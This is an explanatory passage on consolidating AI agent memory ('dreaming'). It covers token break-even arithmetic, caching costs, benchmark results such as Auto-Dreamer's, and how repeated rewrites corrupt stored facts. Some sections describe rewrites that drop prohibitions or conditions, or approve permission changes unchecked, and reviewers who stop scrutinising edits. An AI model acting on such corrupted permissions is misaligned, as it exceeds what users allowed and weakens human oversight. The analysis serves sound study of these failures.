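Reviewers may stop paying attention when they have to check every rewrite. If a nightly job makes 300 edits and a reviewer spends 30 seconds on each, the review takes two and a half hours every day, most of it spent approving harmless merges. Many people would start clicking "approve" with little thought within a week, and the company would then have a record of human approval for edits that had barely been checked. This argument rests on common experience, since there seems to be no published measurement of how many bad memory edits reviewers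 catch or how quickly their attention fades.

Showing people only the risky edits requires a reliable way to decide which edits are risky. A rule that sorts edits by operation would send deletions to a person and approve merges automatically. In the coding agent's list, a person would review the deletion of a note about a finished login fix, while the merge involving the billing permission would be approved automatically. It would be better to sort edits by what they affect, and hold for review any that change a permission, remove a condition or make a claim that the source doesn't contain. A language model would probably have to do that sorting, and it could misread Priya's approval just as the first model did. Someone would then need the old notes and the November 17 transcript to restore the rule.

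## When idle computation pays for itself

A consolidation job uses tokens every time it runs, whether or not anyone uses the result. If an agent studies a contract overnight, the tokens it uses are wasted if nobody opens the contract again, but the work could save many times that number if 50 people ask about the contract the next day.

### The break-even point

Suppose preparing notes takes *C* tokens, and each later question then needs *D* fewer tokens. A token produced while the user waits may cost more than one produced in idle time, so let *t* be the ratio of the two prices. Preparation saves money once the number of questions, *n*, is large enough:

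*n* > *C* / (*t* × *D*)

Let *C* be 20,000 and *D* be 1,000. If waiting tokens cost ten times as much as idle ones, the job pays for itself if there are more than 2 questions. If they cost the same, there must be more than 20.

The model also has to read the notes for each question. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, reading a token costs a fifth as much as writing one, so reading 2,000 tokens of notes costs as much as writing 400. That reduces the saving per question from 1,000 tokens to 600, so at equal prices the job now needs 34 questions to break even. The added cost is smaller when the notes replace the original text, as they do in Lin's method, because the model would have read that text anyway.

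Notes also go out of date. When the contract changes, the agent has to prepare them again, so *n* is the number of questions between rewrites. At equal token prices, a nightly job that uses 20,000 tokens to rebuild all the notes saves money only if the agent gets more than 20 questions a day. An update that uses 2,000 tokens to revise only the changed clauses needs more than two.

### Ten questions about one problem

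Most tests in *Sleep-time Compute* used one question per context, which is the worst case for total compute. Lin's team therefore built a second test set, Multi-Query GSM-Symbolic, from 1,595 school word problems. They used OpenAI's o3-mini to write about ten more questions for each problem and instructed it to keep the number of reasoning steps the same.

The team assumed that computing while a user waits costs ten times as much as computing during idle time (*t* = 10), because hardware set up for fast replies can be roughly that much more expensive to use. With ten questions per context, preparing during idle time cut the average cost per question by a factor of up to 2.5. With only a few questions per context, it compared poorly on total cost.

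The factor of 2.5 is relative to a "single-query baseline", and its meaning depends on what that baseline is. If the baseline answers without notes, and notes cut the tokens per answer fivefold, as in the team's main tests, preparation must have used as many tokens as 20 ordinary answers. At equal prices, ten questions would then cost 2.2 times as much with notes as without. If the baseline is instead a prepared context with only one question, preparation used about as many tokens as four ordinary answers, and ten questions would be 40% cheaper with notes at equal prices. The factor of 2.5 is therefore little help to a developer whose idle tokens aren't ten times cheaper.

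### Predictable questions

Lin's team also looked at which questions benefit most. They gave each context to Llama 2 70B, an older model from Meta, and calculated the probability it assigned to the question that actually followed:

log *p*(*q* | *c*) = Σᵢ log *p*(*q*ᵢ | *c*, *q*₁ … *q*ᵢ₋₁)

Here *c* is the context and *q*ᵢ is the *i*th token of the question. A score closer to zero means a more predictable question. The team sorted the questions into five groups by score and had models answer them with the tersest prompt. Prepared notes improved accuracy more when the questions were more predictable, at both levels of difficulty.

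Predictability may not be the whole explanation. The researchers note that the predictable questions were also far simpler, and the answer to a simple question may already be in the notes. The score also can't help an agent decide whether to prepare, because nobody can calculate it until the question arrives. The agent would have to rely on what people have asked about similar material.

In the break-even formula, unpredictable questions lower the average saving, *D*. If only half the questions draw on the notes, *D* falls from 1,000 to 500, and the job needs more than 40 questions to save money at equal prices.

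### What a waiting token costs

A ratio of 10 is high for December 2026, at least for developers who use the same Claude model for both jobs. Anthropic charges half price for batch processing, which handles many requests without replying immediately. Its fast mode costs twice the standard price and produces tokens up to 2.5 times as fast. The table applies Anthropic's output prices to a job with *C* = 20,000 and *D* = 1,000, leaving out the cost of reading the notes.

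| Model that prepares the notes | Model that answers | *t* | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, batch | Opus 5.5, fast | 4 | More than 5 |
| Opus 5.5, batch | Opus 5.5, standard | 2 | More than 10 |
| Opus 5.5, standard | Opus 5.5, standard | 1 | More than 20 |
| Fable 5.2, standard | Opus 5.5, standard | 0.5 | More than 40 |
| Haiku 5.5, standard | Opus 5.5, standard | 40 | 1 |

The choice of model matters more than the batch discount. Mahes's advice to use a stronger model in the background can make idle tokens more expensive than foreground tokens. Notes from Haiku, Anthropic's cheapest model, cost almost nothing, but a weaker model's notes may save less work.

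A model with cheaper tokens can still cost more per task, because models use different numbers of tokens for the same work. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) compares costs on the coding test FrontierCode 2.0. Fable 5.2 averaged $6.72 per task at its High effort setting. Opus 5.5 averaged $12.82 at its Max setting for a nearly identical score, although its tokens cost half as much. A developer therefore has to measure *C* and *D* for the models in use.

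Many consolidation jobs can't use the batch discount. Anthropic doesn't offer it for sessions in Claude Managed Agents, and charges an extra $0.08 for every hour a session runs. An agent that chooses each file to open based on what it has just read has to wait for each reply before continuing. LightMem's offline update suits batch processing better because it handles each entry separately and could send many requests at once.

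### Waiting time, price and total computation

Preparation can shorten the user's wait, lower the bill or reduce the total number of tokens, but it doesn't necessarily do all three. The next table uses the same job, with Opus 5.5 preparing by batch and answering at the standard price.

| Questions | Waiting tokens, per question | Total price | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,000 fewer | $0.10 higher | 15,000 more |
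| 15 | 1,000 fewer | $0.10 lower | 5,000 more |
| 25 | 1,000 fewer | $0.30 lower | 5,000 fewer |

Idle computation shortens the wait from the first question. It lowers the bill after 10 questions, but reduces total computation only after 20. Between 10 and 20 questions, the developer saves money even though the provider's computers do more work.

A developer who mainly wants shorter waits can also pay for fast mode. If an answer without notes takes 2,000 tokens, fast mode adds 4 cents to each Opus 5.5 answer and cuts the time spent producing it by up to 60%. Preparing notes halves the tokens and costs less than fast mode from the fourth question on. It takes considerably more questions for notes to cost less than using neither option, so the case for preparing them is stronger for a developer who would otherwise pay for fast mode.

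### When a rewrite voids the cache

Prompt caching makes it cheaper to reread the same text. The provider stores the model's processing of the start of a prompt and reuses it when the next request starts the same way. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists the price of cached text as 10% of the normal input price on most models, 5% on Opus 5.5 and 2.5% on Fable 5.2. The match must be exact, and if anything changes, the model must reprocess everything after it.

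Rewriting memory can invalidate a cached prompt. Suppose a 2,000-token memory block comes before a 60,000-token conversation with Opus 5.5. Reading the 62,000 tokens from the cache costs about 1.2 cents. If a memory manager changes the first word of the block, processing and caching the text again on the next request costs 31 cents. Letta's sleep-time agents run every five steps by default, so they could incur this cost several times in one long conversation if the memory blocks come first in the prompt.

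A nightly job rarely has this problem, because the cache will usually have expired anyway by the time the user returns in the morning. Anthropic keeps a cached prompt for five minutes by default, or for an hour at a higher price, and each use restarts that period.

Claude Code protects the cache by delaying updates to instructions and memory. Anthropic's *prompt caching* guide for the program explains that Claude Code reads its main instruction files when a session starts and keeps that copy, so later edits don't affect the prompt. Anthropic places automatic memory in the same part of the prompt, which changes only when a session starts or when the user clears or compacts the conversation. Until then, a correction won't reach a session already under way. Adding the correction as a new message at the end would keep the cache and reach the agent, but the old note would remain in the context.

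### Rereading the history instead

Caching also makes it cheaper for a model to reread the whole history every time instead of using consolidated memory. *Fidelity Before Structure* compared raw text with notes at a similar cost per correct answer. *Beyond the Context Window* (2026) compared rereading the whole history, using GPT-5 mini, with a system that extracts facts from the history once and answers from those. The history was 101,601 tokens long, and rereading it got a 90% discount on input after the first turn. The table shows the total cost per user in cents, including fact extraction.

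| Turns | Extracted facts | Rereading everything |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.68 | 5.88 |
| 15 | 6.34 | 7.68 |
| 20 | 7.00 | 9.47 |

The break-even point differed by at most one turn across histories of 100,000, 200,000 and 500,000 tokens, because the cost of rereading grows along with the cost of extraction.

The caching discount makes a much bigger difference. Without it, extracted facts would have been cheaper by the second turn, judging by the totals. So the case for memory is stronger for someone who asks one question a day, after the cache has expired, than for someone who asks ten in a row.

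*MemoryCPT* (2026) builds a memory store offline from the LoCoMo conversations. If the store is used for only one question, that question costs 2.6 cents. With 50 to 100 questions, the average cost per question approaches 0.06 cents, compared with 0.035 cents if building the store were free. An assistant in regular use can therefore recover the cost of building a memory of this size quite soon.

### Pages for a whole company

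The linked pages that Claude built from Stainless's files took much more computation. 机器之心 reports that adding the pages to a search tool saved about 20,000 tokens per question. If each of the 128 sessions used a million tokens, a figure assumed here for illustration, building the pages took 128 million tokens, and it would take 6,400 questions to save that many. The 25 questions in Anthropic's test saved about 500,000 tokens, half of what one such session would have used.

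The true break-even point could be far from 6,400 questions. At 100,000 tokens per session, it would be 640. But if the agents read all 420 million tokens of source files once, it would take 21,000 questions to recover the tokens used for reading, not counting those used to write pages.

Ten people who each ask two questions a day would take 320 working days to ask 6,400 questions, and by then many pages might need rewriting. A thousand people asking at the same rate would reach that total on the fourth day. Shared material is therefore a better candidate for heavy preparation than one person's notes, as long as the questions keep coming and the files don't change much.

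Measuring savings in money rather than tokens could lead to a different conclusion. Much of the saving probably comes from text the agent no longer has to read. At Opus 5.5's prices, 20,000 tokens of fresh input cost 8 cents, but if most of that text would have come from the cache, the saving is closer to 0.4 cents. The sessions that built the pages may have used cached text too, so a proper calculation would need Anthropic's bills for both building and using the pages.

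### Dreaming for free users

A company that consolidates memory for every user also spends computation on those who rarely return. In June 2026, OpenAI said it had cut the computation needed to serve dreaming to free users by about a factor of five. Before that, it had no version for them that was both good enough and practical at that scale. The reduction let it start offering dreaming to free users and give Plus and Pro subscribers more memory capacity.

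If the whole reduction came from preparation, the break-even number would also fall by a factor of five, so a job that had broken even at 20 questions would break even at 4. OpenAI gave no absolute figures for computation or for how often free users return, so ChatGPT's break-even number is unknown.

Saving tokens is unlikely to be OpenAI's main purpose. Remembered details can make a prompt longer, in which case *D* is negative and no number of questions makes up for the tokens used in consolidation. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks what to buy for automatic flash control underwater. Without memory, ChatGPT gives a general checklist, but with memory it recommends a part that fits the user's camera. OpenAI is paying for that improvement, which the break-even formula doesn't include.

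## Whether consolidated memory improves performance

Answer quality is harder to measure than token use. When a customer reports that an agent improved after memory consolidation, the cause might be the consolidation itself, having any notes at all, or something else that changed in the same month. A good test would run the same agent under four conditions: no memory, its original notes, consolidated notes, and search over its old transcripts.

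Few studies cover all four. *Auto-Dreamer*, published in May 2026 by researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and the University of California San Diego, covers the first three. It also compares its method with nine other memory systems, but none of them simply searches the transcripts.

### Replacing a region of memory

In Auto-Dreamer, a language model writes rough notes after each task on what might be useful again. A note can be a fact, such as where a bathroom usually has its toilet paper, or a procedure, such as cooling an object by leaving it in the fridge. Each note links to the transcript it came from. The model writes new notes without reading the older ones, so repetitions and contradictions build up.

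After a set number of tasks, a second model, the consolidator, works on part of the memory. This region, *R*, contains the notes written since the last round and any older notes that the agent retrieved in the meantime. The consolidator treats *R* as read-only evidence. It can search the memory, open individual notes and read the linked transcripts, and then it writes a new set of notes, *S*. The system swaps one set for the other:

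*B*\* = (*B* \ *R*) ∪ *S*

The new memory *B*\* is the old memory *B* with the notes in *R* replaced by those in *S*.

In LightMem, a note survives unless the model changes or deletes it. Auto-Dreamer instead uses region rewriting, which drops a note from the active memory unless the consolidator writes its content again. This removes duplicates without having to find them, but it also removes anything the consolidator overlooks. A new note most commonly draws on five old ones.

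### Rewarding notes that matter

The consolidator is a version of Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, that the researchers trained by reinforcement learning. For each region, it wrote eight different replacement sets. A task agent then tried a batch of practice tasks with each set as its only memory, so that older notes couldn't take the credit for a good result. Each set earned this reward:

*r* = *U*(*S*) + *α* [*U*(*S*) − 𝔼 *U*(*S*′)]

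*U*(*S*) is the agent's average score with the full set of notes. *S*′ is the same set with some notes hidden at random, and 𝔼 is the average over those random choices. The bracket measures how much the agent's average score drops when notes are hidden, and *α* sets the weight given to that drop.

Suppose the agent scores 0.60 with the full set of notes and 0.50 on average with some hidden. If *α* is 0.5, the reward is 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.65. If another set contains each of these notes twice, the agent still scores 0.60, but hiding a few notes barely lowers the score because copies remain, so the reward is barely above 0.60. A harmful note can make the bracketed term negative, since the agent does better when that note is hidden. A consolidator trained without this term still learned to raise the agent's score, but the memory grew rapidly during training.

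### Three kinds of task

The researchers tested the trained consolidator on three benchmarks. In ScienceWorld (660 tasks), an agent carries out science experiments by typing commands. In ALFWorld (274 tasks), it does household chores the same way. WebArena (117 tasks) has tasks on websites, including an online shop and the code-hosting service GitLab. The agent started each benchmark with an empty memory and saw each task once.

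The table shows the percentage of tasks the agent completed, along with the size of its memory at the end of ScienceWorld. Among the other systems listed, Mem0 stores short facts, AWM stores workflows from successful runs, and UMEM uses a model trained to manage notes.

| Memory system | ScienceWorld | ALFWorld | WebArena | ScienceWorld memory, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.7 | 30.8 | 44.6 | 0 |
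| Mem0 | 26.8 | 30.6 | 50.3 | 89,854 |
| LightMem | 28.1 | 31.2 | 52.0 | 272,074 |
| AWM | 30.2 | 32.8 | 52.0 | 3,877 |
| UMEM | 34.1 | 58.4 | Not tested | 80,918 |
| Auto-Dreamer | 41.1 | 60.2 | 52.3 | 6,947 |

Auto-Dreamer has a large lead only on ScienceWorld. Its seven-point lead there amounts to about 46 more successes on 660 tasks, which chance would seldom produce, and its memory was about 12 times smaller than UMEM's. On ALFWorld, it leads UMEM by about five tasks, with a memory about six times smaller. On WebArena, its lead is less than one task, and AWM's memory was slightly smaller than Auto-Dreamer's. The Auto-Dreamer paper acknowledges that no runs were repeated to measure how much the scores vary.

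Auto-Dreamer was trained on other ScienceWorld tasks, while the UMEM model in the comparison was trained on ALFWorld. This makes Auto-Dreamer's seven-point lead on ScienceWorld less impressive and its narrow lead on ALFWorld more so. On WebArena, Auto-Dreamer used a different model to write its notes, so the consolidator's skill carried over to notes from a model it had not trained with.

LightMem is the closest rival to *Auto-Dreamer* in design because it also takes quick notes and consolidates them later. Its consolidation relies on prompts rather than training, and on ScienceWorld the agent did slightly worse with LightMem than with no memory. That test wasn't quite fair, because LightMem was built for conversations and *Auto-Dreamer* left out the step in which it groups turns by topic. On WebArena, LightMem raised the success rate by more than seven points, so prompted consolidation can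 help agents with some tasks.

A second experiment suggests that some of these systems failed because the agent couldn't find the right notes. The researchers gave each system the same small collection of notes, ran the consolidation step once in systems that had one, and tested the agent on new tasks. With fewer notes to search, some rivals did much better than in the main tests, although others, including UMEM, did worse. On ScienceWorld, Auto-Dreamer scored 44.3%, Mem0 42.0% and LightMem 31.8%, compared with 29.6% for an agent with no memory. On ALFWorld, Auto-Dreamer scored 72.7% and LightMem 40.6%. The best rival there was ExpeL, which extracts rules from successful and failed attempts and scored 70.1%.

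Mem0's memory held about 1,600 tokens in this experiment. It held nearly 90,000 at the end of the long run, where Mem0 scored below an agent with no memory. In the main tests, the agent usually read only the three notes that seemed most relevant at the start of a task, so a large collection put Mem0 at a severe disadvantage. *Auto-Dreamer* acknowledges that this limit favors small memories. An agent that could read 30 notes would probably need a consolidator less, but it would use more tokens on every task.

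### What training adds

*Auto-Dreamer* compares its trained consolidator with the same model given only a prompt. Both versions have the same tools and the same access to transcripts. This comparison is more useful to most developers, who can prompt a model to tidy its notes but won't train one to do it.

| Consolidator | ScienceWorld | ALFWorld | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 31.4 | 59.2 | 46.6 |
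| Trained | 41.1 | 60.2 | 52.3 |

The model did not need training to shrink the memory. On ScienceWorld, the notes came to 61,679 tokens without consolidation and 5,700 when the untrained model consolidated them. Across the three benchmarks, the untrained model cut the memory to between a sixth and an eleventh of its size.

On ScienceWorld, a system not trained to choose what to keep beat an agent with no memory by less than three points, and training added nearly ten more. Training added almost six points on WebArena. On ALFWorld, almost all of the improvement came without training, but that improvement is measured against an agent with no memory, so it includes the benefit of having any notes at all.

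Developers direct Claude's dreaming with instructions, as in the untrained version, but it runs on far stronger models than Qwen3-14B, so the untrained version's weak scores are a poor guide to what dreaming can do. Those results do show that an agent's memory can become much shorter and tidier while the agent succeeds hardly more often, so developers can't judge consolidation by how neat the notes look.

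How often the consolidator runs also affects performance. The main ScienceWorld test ran it after every ten tasks. Running it after every task gave worse results, probably because one session contains too little to reveal a pattern. Running it every 20 tasks was also worse, and the researchers suspect that the larger, noisier region strained the model's limits on context and tool use. ALFWorld was less sensitive to the interval, with scores within about five points of one another. Running the consolidator every five tasks there was 1.1 points better than the main setting of eight. A nightly job may process one task or 500, so triggering consolidation by task count could work better than running it on a schedule.

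### When a general rule helps

In one ScienceWorld task, the agent had to find the longest-lived animal and then the shortest-lived. The original notes contained answers from earlier versions of the task. One listed the crocodile as the longest-lived animal and another listed the sea turtle. A third contained a mistake about an elephant, which led the agent to type a command about an "adult adult elephant" that didn't exist. The agent repeated the command 16 times until it ran out of steps.

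Auto-Dreamer had replaced those notes with a procedure for comparing the animals on the list, starting with the longest lifespan. Using that procedure, the agent picked the elephant and then the dragonfly, and finished in three steps. The consolidator only had to detect that the answer changed from task to task while the method stayed the same, without settling whether crocodiles outlive sea turtles.

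The same tendency also hurt performance in ALFWorld. In one task, the agent had to examine an alarm clock under a desk lamp, but the clock and lamp were on different desks. The trained consolidator had replaced notes about particular places with general advice on light sources and on examining objects. Without a location, the agent kept examining the wrong desk and failed.

The untrained version tended to do better on tasks of that type because it kept more specific details. Without those tasks, the trained version's lead on ALFWorld grows from 1.0 to 4.9 points. Training in ScienceWorld had taught the consolidator to generalize, and it kept doing so on these tasks even though the agent needed the details.

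A single note doesn't show whether a detail will matter again, but a consolidator could compare tasks and keep the details that stay the same. In an office with fixed desks, for example, it would keep "the lamp is on desk 1" and drop the answer to last week's quiz. It is safer to write the general rule and link it to the specific cases. Auto-Dreamer's notes have such links, but only the consolidator can follow them; the agent doing the task sees just the notes.

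### Documents that an agent has to search

Questions about documents put memory to a different use, because the agent needs facts from a large collection rather than lessons from its own attempts. Anthropic tested this in November 2026 with the linked pages that Claude built from Stainless's files. There were 25 questions, and the score was the share of grading criteria that Claude's answers met. 机器之心 reports these results, in percent:

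| What Claude could use | Earliest pages, after 2 sessions | Pages after 128 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Pages alone | 13 | 48 |
| Pages and search | 54 | 61 |

Searching the original files without the pages scored 53%. The pages became much more useful as Claude worked on them, but on their own they never scored as high as search. This is unsurprising because any summary short enough for an agent to read would leave out almost everything in so many files. The pages work better as a guide to finding information in the files. When used this way, the earliest pages added only one point to the search score, and the finished ones added eight.

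An eight-point margin on 25 questions is about equal to full marks on two more questions, so another set of questions could easily give a different margin. The steady rise in the pages' own score is better evidence that the sessions were adding useful information.

The second experiment used files about company mergers from Harvey's LAB benchmark, in which Claude writes legal briefs that graders check against a list of criteria. More than half of the 24 questions required information from several documents, and many also required judgment or arithmetic. Claude met 87% of the criteria when it consulted its pages and 73% when it only searched. This collection was much smaller, so the pages could cover most of the important information.

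Another LAB task showed no clear gain. The facts required for grading were often in a single file, where an ordinary search could find them. Consolidation also failed when the pages grew longer than their ten source documents, which 机器之心 compares to the map in Borges's story that was as big as the empire it depicted. Claude had rearranged the material without abstracting anything from it.

*8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) draws on these results to recommend adding structure first to work where search keeps falling short. That advice is sensible, but the comparison with search is incomplete. The pages came from many sessions of work before the questions arrived, so an agent that only searched should also get extra time to search repeatedly, check for missing documents and combine what it found. If it then reached 87% on the merger questions, the benefit of the pages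 would be speed and cost rather than better answers.

Anthropic was also testing its own product and chose which tasks to describe, although it included two that went badly. The results depend on the instructions as well. Claude's pages for one acquisition left out contract terms until Claude revised its own instructions for building them. *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* cautions against ranking memory methods across these experiments, which used different models, data and scoring.

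### How far ordinary notes go

Some of the improvement that people credit to consolidation may come from notes that an agent could write while it works. Anthropic tested such notes on Continual Learning Bench, in which an agent answers a series of questions by querying a database. After each answer, the agent sees the correct one and can save a note. It starts the next question in a new session with only its folder of notes. After a mistake, the agent can guess the cause, check that guess, and write down a rule for later questions.

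According to *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)*, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.655 without memory and 0.838 with it, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 went from 0.644 to 0.833. These large gains came from notes that the agents wrote between questions, without a separate manager. Comparing dreaming only with an agent that had no memory would therefore wrongly credit all of these gains to consolidation.

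机器之心 reports that older models took worse notes. Sonnet 4.6 left scattered files of guesses that it had never checked. Opus 4.7 gathered its notes into one reference document and began to mark which facts it had confirmed. Opus 5 was the first to record, in most of its notes, a rule, how it knew the rule was right, and any problems it had met. Opus 5 was thus already doing much of what a consolidation job would do.

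Changing the instructions could also make a big difference. When Anthropic told Sonnet 4.6 to read its notes before answering and to test its guesses, its score rose from 0.364 to 0.641, according to Lorica. That instruction costs far less than a background job, so a developer should try it first.

A bad instruction about what to record can undo the benefit of memory. When Anthropic told Opus 5 and Opus 4.7 to record only their failures, both models lost most of the improvement they had gained from memory. An agent can learn from its failures, but it also needs to remember queries that worked, or it may have to find them again. Developers who give a consolidation job detailed rules about what to keep run a similar risk.

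These results depend on the benchmark giving the correct answer every time, which lets an agent check its rule at once. A person who gets a mediocre restaurant suggestion may just close the app without giving feedback. The experiments don't test whether consolidation helps more when feedback is rare. It could, since a job that processes many sessions may detect a pattern that no single session confirms.

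### How much to compress

Even correct notes can keep an agent from reading other useful ones. If an agent reads only the three notes closest to its task and ten notes repeat the same lesson, all three may look highly relevant but contain only that lesson.

*Decocted Experience Improves Test-Time Inference in LLM Agents* (2026) tested an agent with memories of different sizes and found that it performed best with one of intermediate size. The researchers made the smaller memories using k-means clustering, which sorts items into a chosen number of groups by similarity. The full memory always gave the closest matches to a new task, but moderate consolidation improved performance by removing repetition while keeping the variety of experiences. Much heavier compression removed essential information, and performance dropped noticeably.

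A memory that is small enough can still fail if the agent doesn't see the right part of it. Lorica describes an agent framework tested on Continual-ARC, a benchmark of recurring puzzles. The framework had stored a rule for every puzzle that came back, but it automatically selected six notes before the agent had seen the task. The right rule was among them on only 40 of the 154 occasions when it was available. Merging duplicates might have made room for other notes, but choosing the notes after the agent had seen the puzzle would have addressed the problem more directly.

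In these results, the best size for a memory depends on how the agent searches it. A system that always loads three notes gains a lot from consolidation, while one that reads 30 and discards the irrelevant ones gains less. The best size also depends on what the notes contain. An agent can merge ten descriptions of the same way to cool an object into one, but it has to keep the location of each of ten lamps.

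### Gains that don't last

*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reported less favorable results on some of the same benchmarks. The researchers had agents repeatedly distill their past attempts into a text memory on ALFWorld, ScienceWorld, WebShop (simulated online shopping), and AppWorld (simulated everyday apps). Performance improved briefly or leveled off, then declined, and some agents ended up doing worse than they did without any memory. On WebShop, memory distilled with AWM became less useful as more experience went into it, while unedited records of past attempts remained useful.

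Auto-Dreamer ran about 66 times over 660 ScienceWorld tasks and still finished well ahead of an agent with no memory, so repeated consolidation evidently doesn't have to hurt performance. Several differences could explain the contrast. Auto-Dreamer was trained for success on later tasks, with rewards for memories whose removal would hurt the agent. It could also reread the original transcripts whenever it rewrote their notes, and it didn't change older notes that the agent hadn't recently used. The two studies don't show which of these differences matters most.

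These results show why a short trial is a poor test. A developer who runs dreaming for a week and gets better results may be seeing the brief improvement that comes before the decline. A fair trial should run for many rounds, measure success on new tasks, and compare the agent with one that has no memory.

An agent that never revises its notes can perform worse than one with no memory. Bronsdon (2026), in *The State of Agent Memory*, cites an experiment in which facts changed after an agent had recorded them. An agent that only added notes scored 0.21, while one with no memory scored 0.31. A person or a program has to work out which facts are still true, either before the agent reads the notes or as it reads them.

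Consolidation doesn't always succeed. *Use and Disuse* (2026) examined failures on one memory benchmark and found two kinds. In some cases, consolidation had lost an update, so the agent never saw the new value. In others, the relevant evidence was still in memory, but the agent chose the obsolete value. Better records would fix only the first kind of failure.

### Answers in many places

The merger questions suggest that preparation helps most when an answer draws on several documents. Suppose an answer needs four facts from four documents, and a search has an 80% chance of finding each one. If the chances are independent, the agent finds all four only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). If a page already gathers the four facts, the agent needs only one successful search. When the answer is in a single document, the agent has an 80% chance with or without the page, so preparation helps much less.

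Conversations can test this idea because some questions about them depend on several sessions. *Human-Inspired Memory Architecture for LLM Agents* (2026) tested a system with six memory mechanisms and found that removing duplicates accounted for most of the effect. On the version of LongMemEval with longer histories, the system scored 70.1%, compared with 71.2% for its baseline. It beat the baseline by 1.2 points on questions that draw on several sessions and by 3.0 points on questions about time. Those gains are in the expected direction but too small to be strong evidence.

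On the shorter version, the system scored 76.8% against 78.4%, a difference within the margin of error. It scored 13.3 points higher on recalling users' preferences. Users may never state a preference, such as liking quiet hotels, in one clear sentence, so a passage search can easily miss it. The researchers, who were testing their own system, call the gain in preference recall "directional", meaning that it suggests an improvement but doesn't establish one. In a separate test based on the code editor VS Code, the same approach removed 58% of the stored material, and 97.2% of its decisions about what to keep were right.

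This is fairly consistent with the poor results for processed memory on questions about exact details. Consolidation helps when an agent must combine many sources or learn a method from repeated attempts. It does little when the agent needs a fact from a single file, and it can do harm when the task depends on a specific detail that a summary would drop. Even with scattered facts, the processed memories in Bao and colleagues' tests did almost as badly as raw search when a change to one fact affected another.

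Most of the favorable evidence comes from people testing systems they built, and the document experiments used only a few dozen questions. A company can run a better test for its own purposes. Lorica recommends comparing an agent with an identical one whose memory is wiped between tasks, and tracking accuracy, cost and how often a person has to step in. This would show whether the memory helps at all. The company should also test a third agent that searches the original records, to see whether consolidated memory improves on search alone, which scored 53% on Stainless's files before Claude had written any pages.

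## Whether repeated rewriting corrupts what an agent believes

An agent's "beliefs" here are the statements in its memory that it acts on without checking. A memory store can raise an agent's success rate and still contain false statements, because most tasks don't use them. A wrong note about a customer's contract does no harm until someone asks about the contract. By then, a nightly job may have rewritten the note dozens of times, and any of those rewrites could have introduced the mistake.

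### What a rewrite can get wrong

| Error | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A detail dropped | "Allergic to penicillin." | "Has a drug allergy." |
| A guess turned into a fact | "Sam might be leaving the company." | "Sam is leaving the company." |
| A condition lost | "Deliver to the office, only on weekdays." | "Deliver to the office." |
| Two people merged | "Anna Reed handles contracts." "Anna Reid handles payroll." | "Anna Reed handles contracts and payroll." |
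| A prohibition summarized away | "Draft replies to customers, but never send them." | "Handles replies to customers." |

Some of these errors are easier to notice than others. "Has a drug allergy" is vague enough that a careful agent would ask which drug. Auto-Dreamer lost detail in a similar way when it replaced the location of one particular lamp with general advice about lamps. But "Sam is leaving the company" gives an agent no reason to ask anything. Merging Anna Reed with Anna Reid could send salary records to the wrong person. When a prohibition disappears, nothing in the notes indicates that it existed.

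One rewrite can make several errors at once. Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, give an unedited example from HaluMem, a benchmark of long conversations. The conversations established that Sharon Brown aspired to found a sports academy and, separately, that she had a supportive social network. In the stored memory, she was "actively building" the academy with her network's support, although nobody had mentioned that she had started or that her network was helping.

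Errors can also build up through changes too small to look like mistakes. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) illustrates how repeated summaries can exaggerate a mild preference until the agent does something the user never wanted. For instance, "likes aisle seats" could become "prefers aisle seats" and then "only flies in aisle seats", and the agent would turn down the one direct flight because only a window seat was left.

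### A simple model of drift

Suppose that each nightly rewrite has a 1% chance of losing or altering a given fact, regardless of what happened on other nights. The chance that the fact survives *n* nights is:

*P*(*n*) = 0.99ⁿ

If each nightly rewrite corrupts about 1% of the facts that are still intact, about 74 out of 100 facts would be intact after 30 nights and three after 365. But comparing one night's notes with the next would show only about one mistake in a hundred, which would seem like a good result.

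In practice, some facts are more easily corrupted than others. If half of them never change and the other half each have a 2% chance of changing each night, the average on the first night is still 1%, but about half the facts survive the year. By then the nightly error rate would have fallen almost to zero because nearly all the fragile facts would already have changed, and a developer watching only that rate would think the consolidation job was improving.

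The number *n* should also count rewrites rather than nights, because Auto-Dreamer leaves older notes unchanged unless the agent has recently retrieved them.

The losses accumulate because each job starts from the previous job's output. If Monday's job drops "only on weekdays", Tuesday's job reads a note without that condition, and even a perfect model would copy the mistake. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) describes the same limit within a session, where information that one compaction discards cannot reach the model in later steps.

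*Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) tested whether models could recover the right value after their memory had drifted. Success depended on whether the memory still contained the source. More capable models recovered more when part of the source remained, but did no better when it was gone. Models that answered anyway gave wrong values with confidence, so a partial memory could do more harm than an empty one.

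A transcript breaks this chain because it still contains the condition that Monday's job dropped. Suppose that each night, a check against the transcripts repairs a wrong fact with probability *r*. In the long run, the share of correct facts, *s*, settles where new errors and repairs balance:

0.01 × *s* = *r* × (1 − *s*), so *s* = *r* / (*r* + 0.01)

| Chance that a nightly check repairs an error | Facts correct in the long run |
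|---|---|
| 0% (summaries of summaries) | 0% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 10% | 91% |
| 50% | 98% |

Even a check that repairs only one error in ten each night would keep 91% of the facts correct indefinitely. However, the calculation assumes that an error missed one night may be repaired on a later night. If a remark in the transcript is ambiguous, the same model could misread it every night and would then have almost no chance of repairing that fact.

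The job also has to read the transcripts that the notes came from. Anthropic limits a dreaming job to 100 transcripts, so in a store that has grown over thousands of sessions, many notes will come from sessions outside the batch. When the job rewrites those notes, it is summarizing a summary, even though it has access to other transcripts.

### Errors over several rounds

Liu and Zhao measured how notes changed as models repeatedly extracted and consolidated them. They counted errors about when an event happened and errors about its status, such as treating a plan as a completed event. The table shows the percentage of notes with each type of error.

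| Model | Error | At extraction | By round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Time | 8.4 | 69.7 |
| Gemma | Status | 15.8 | 78.1 |
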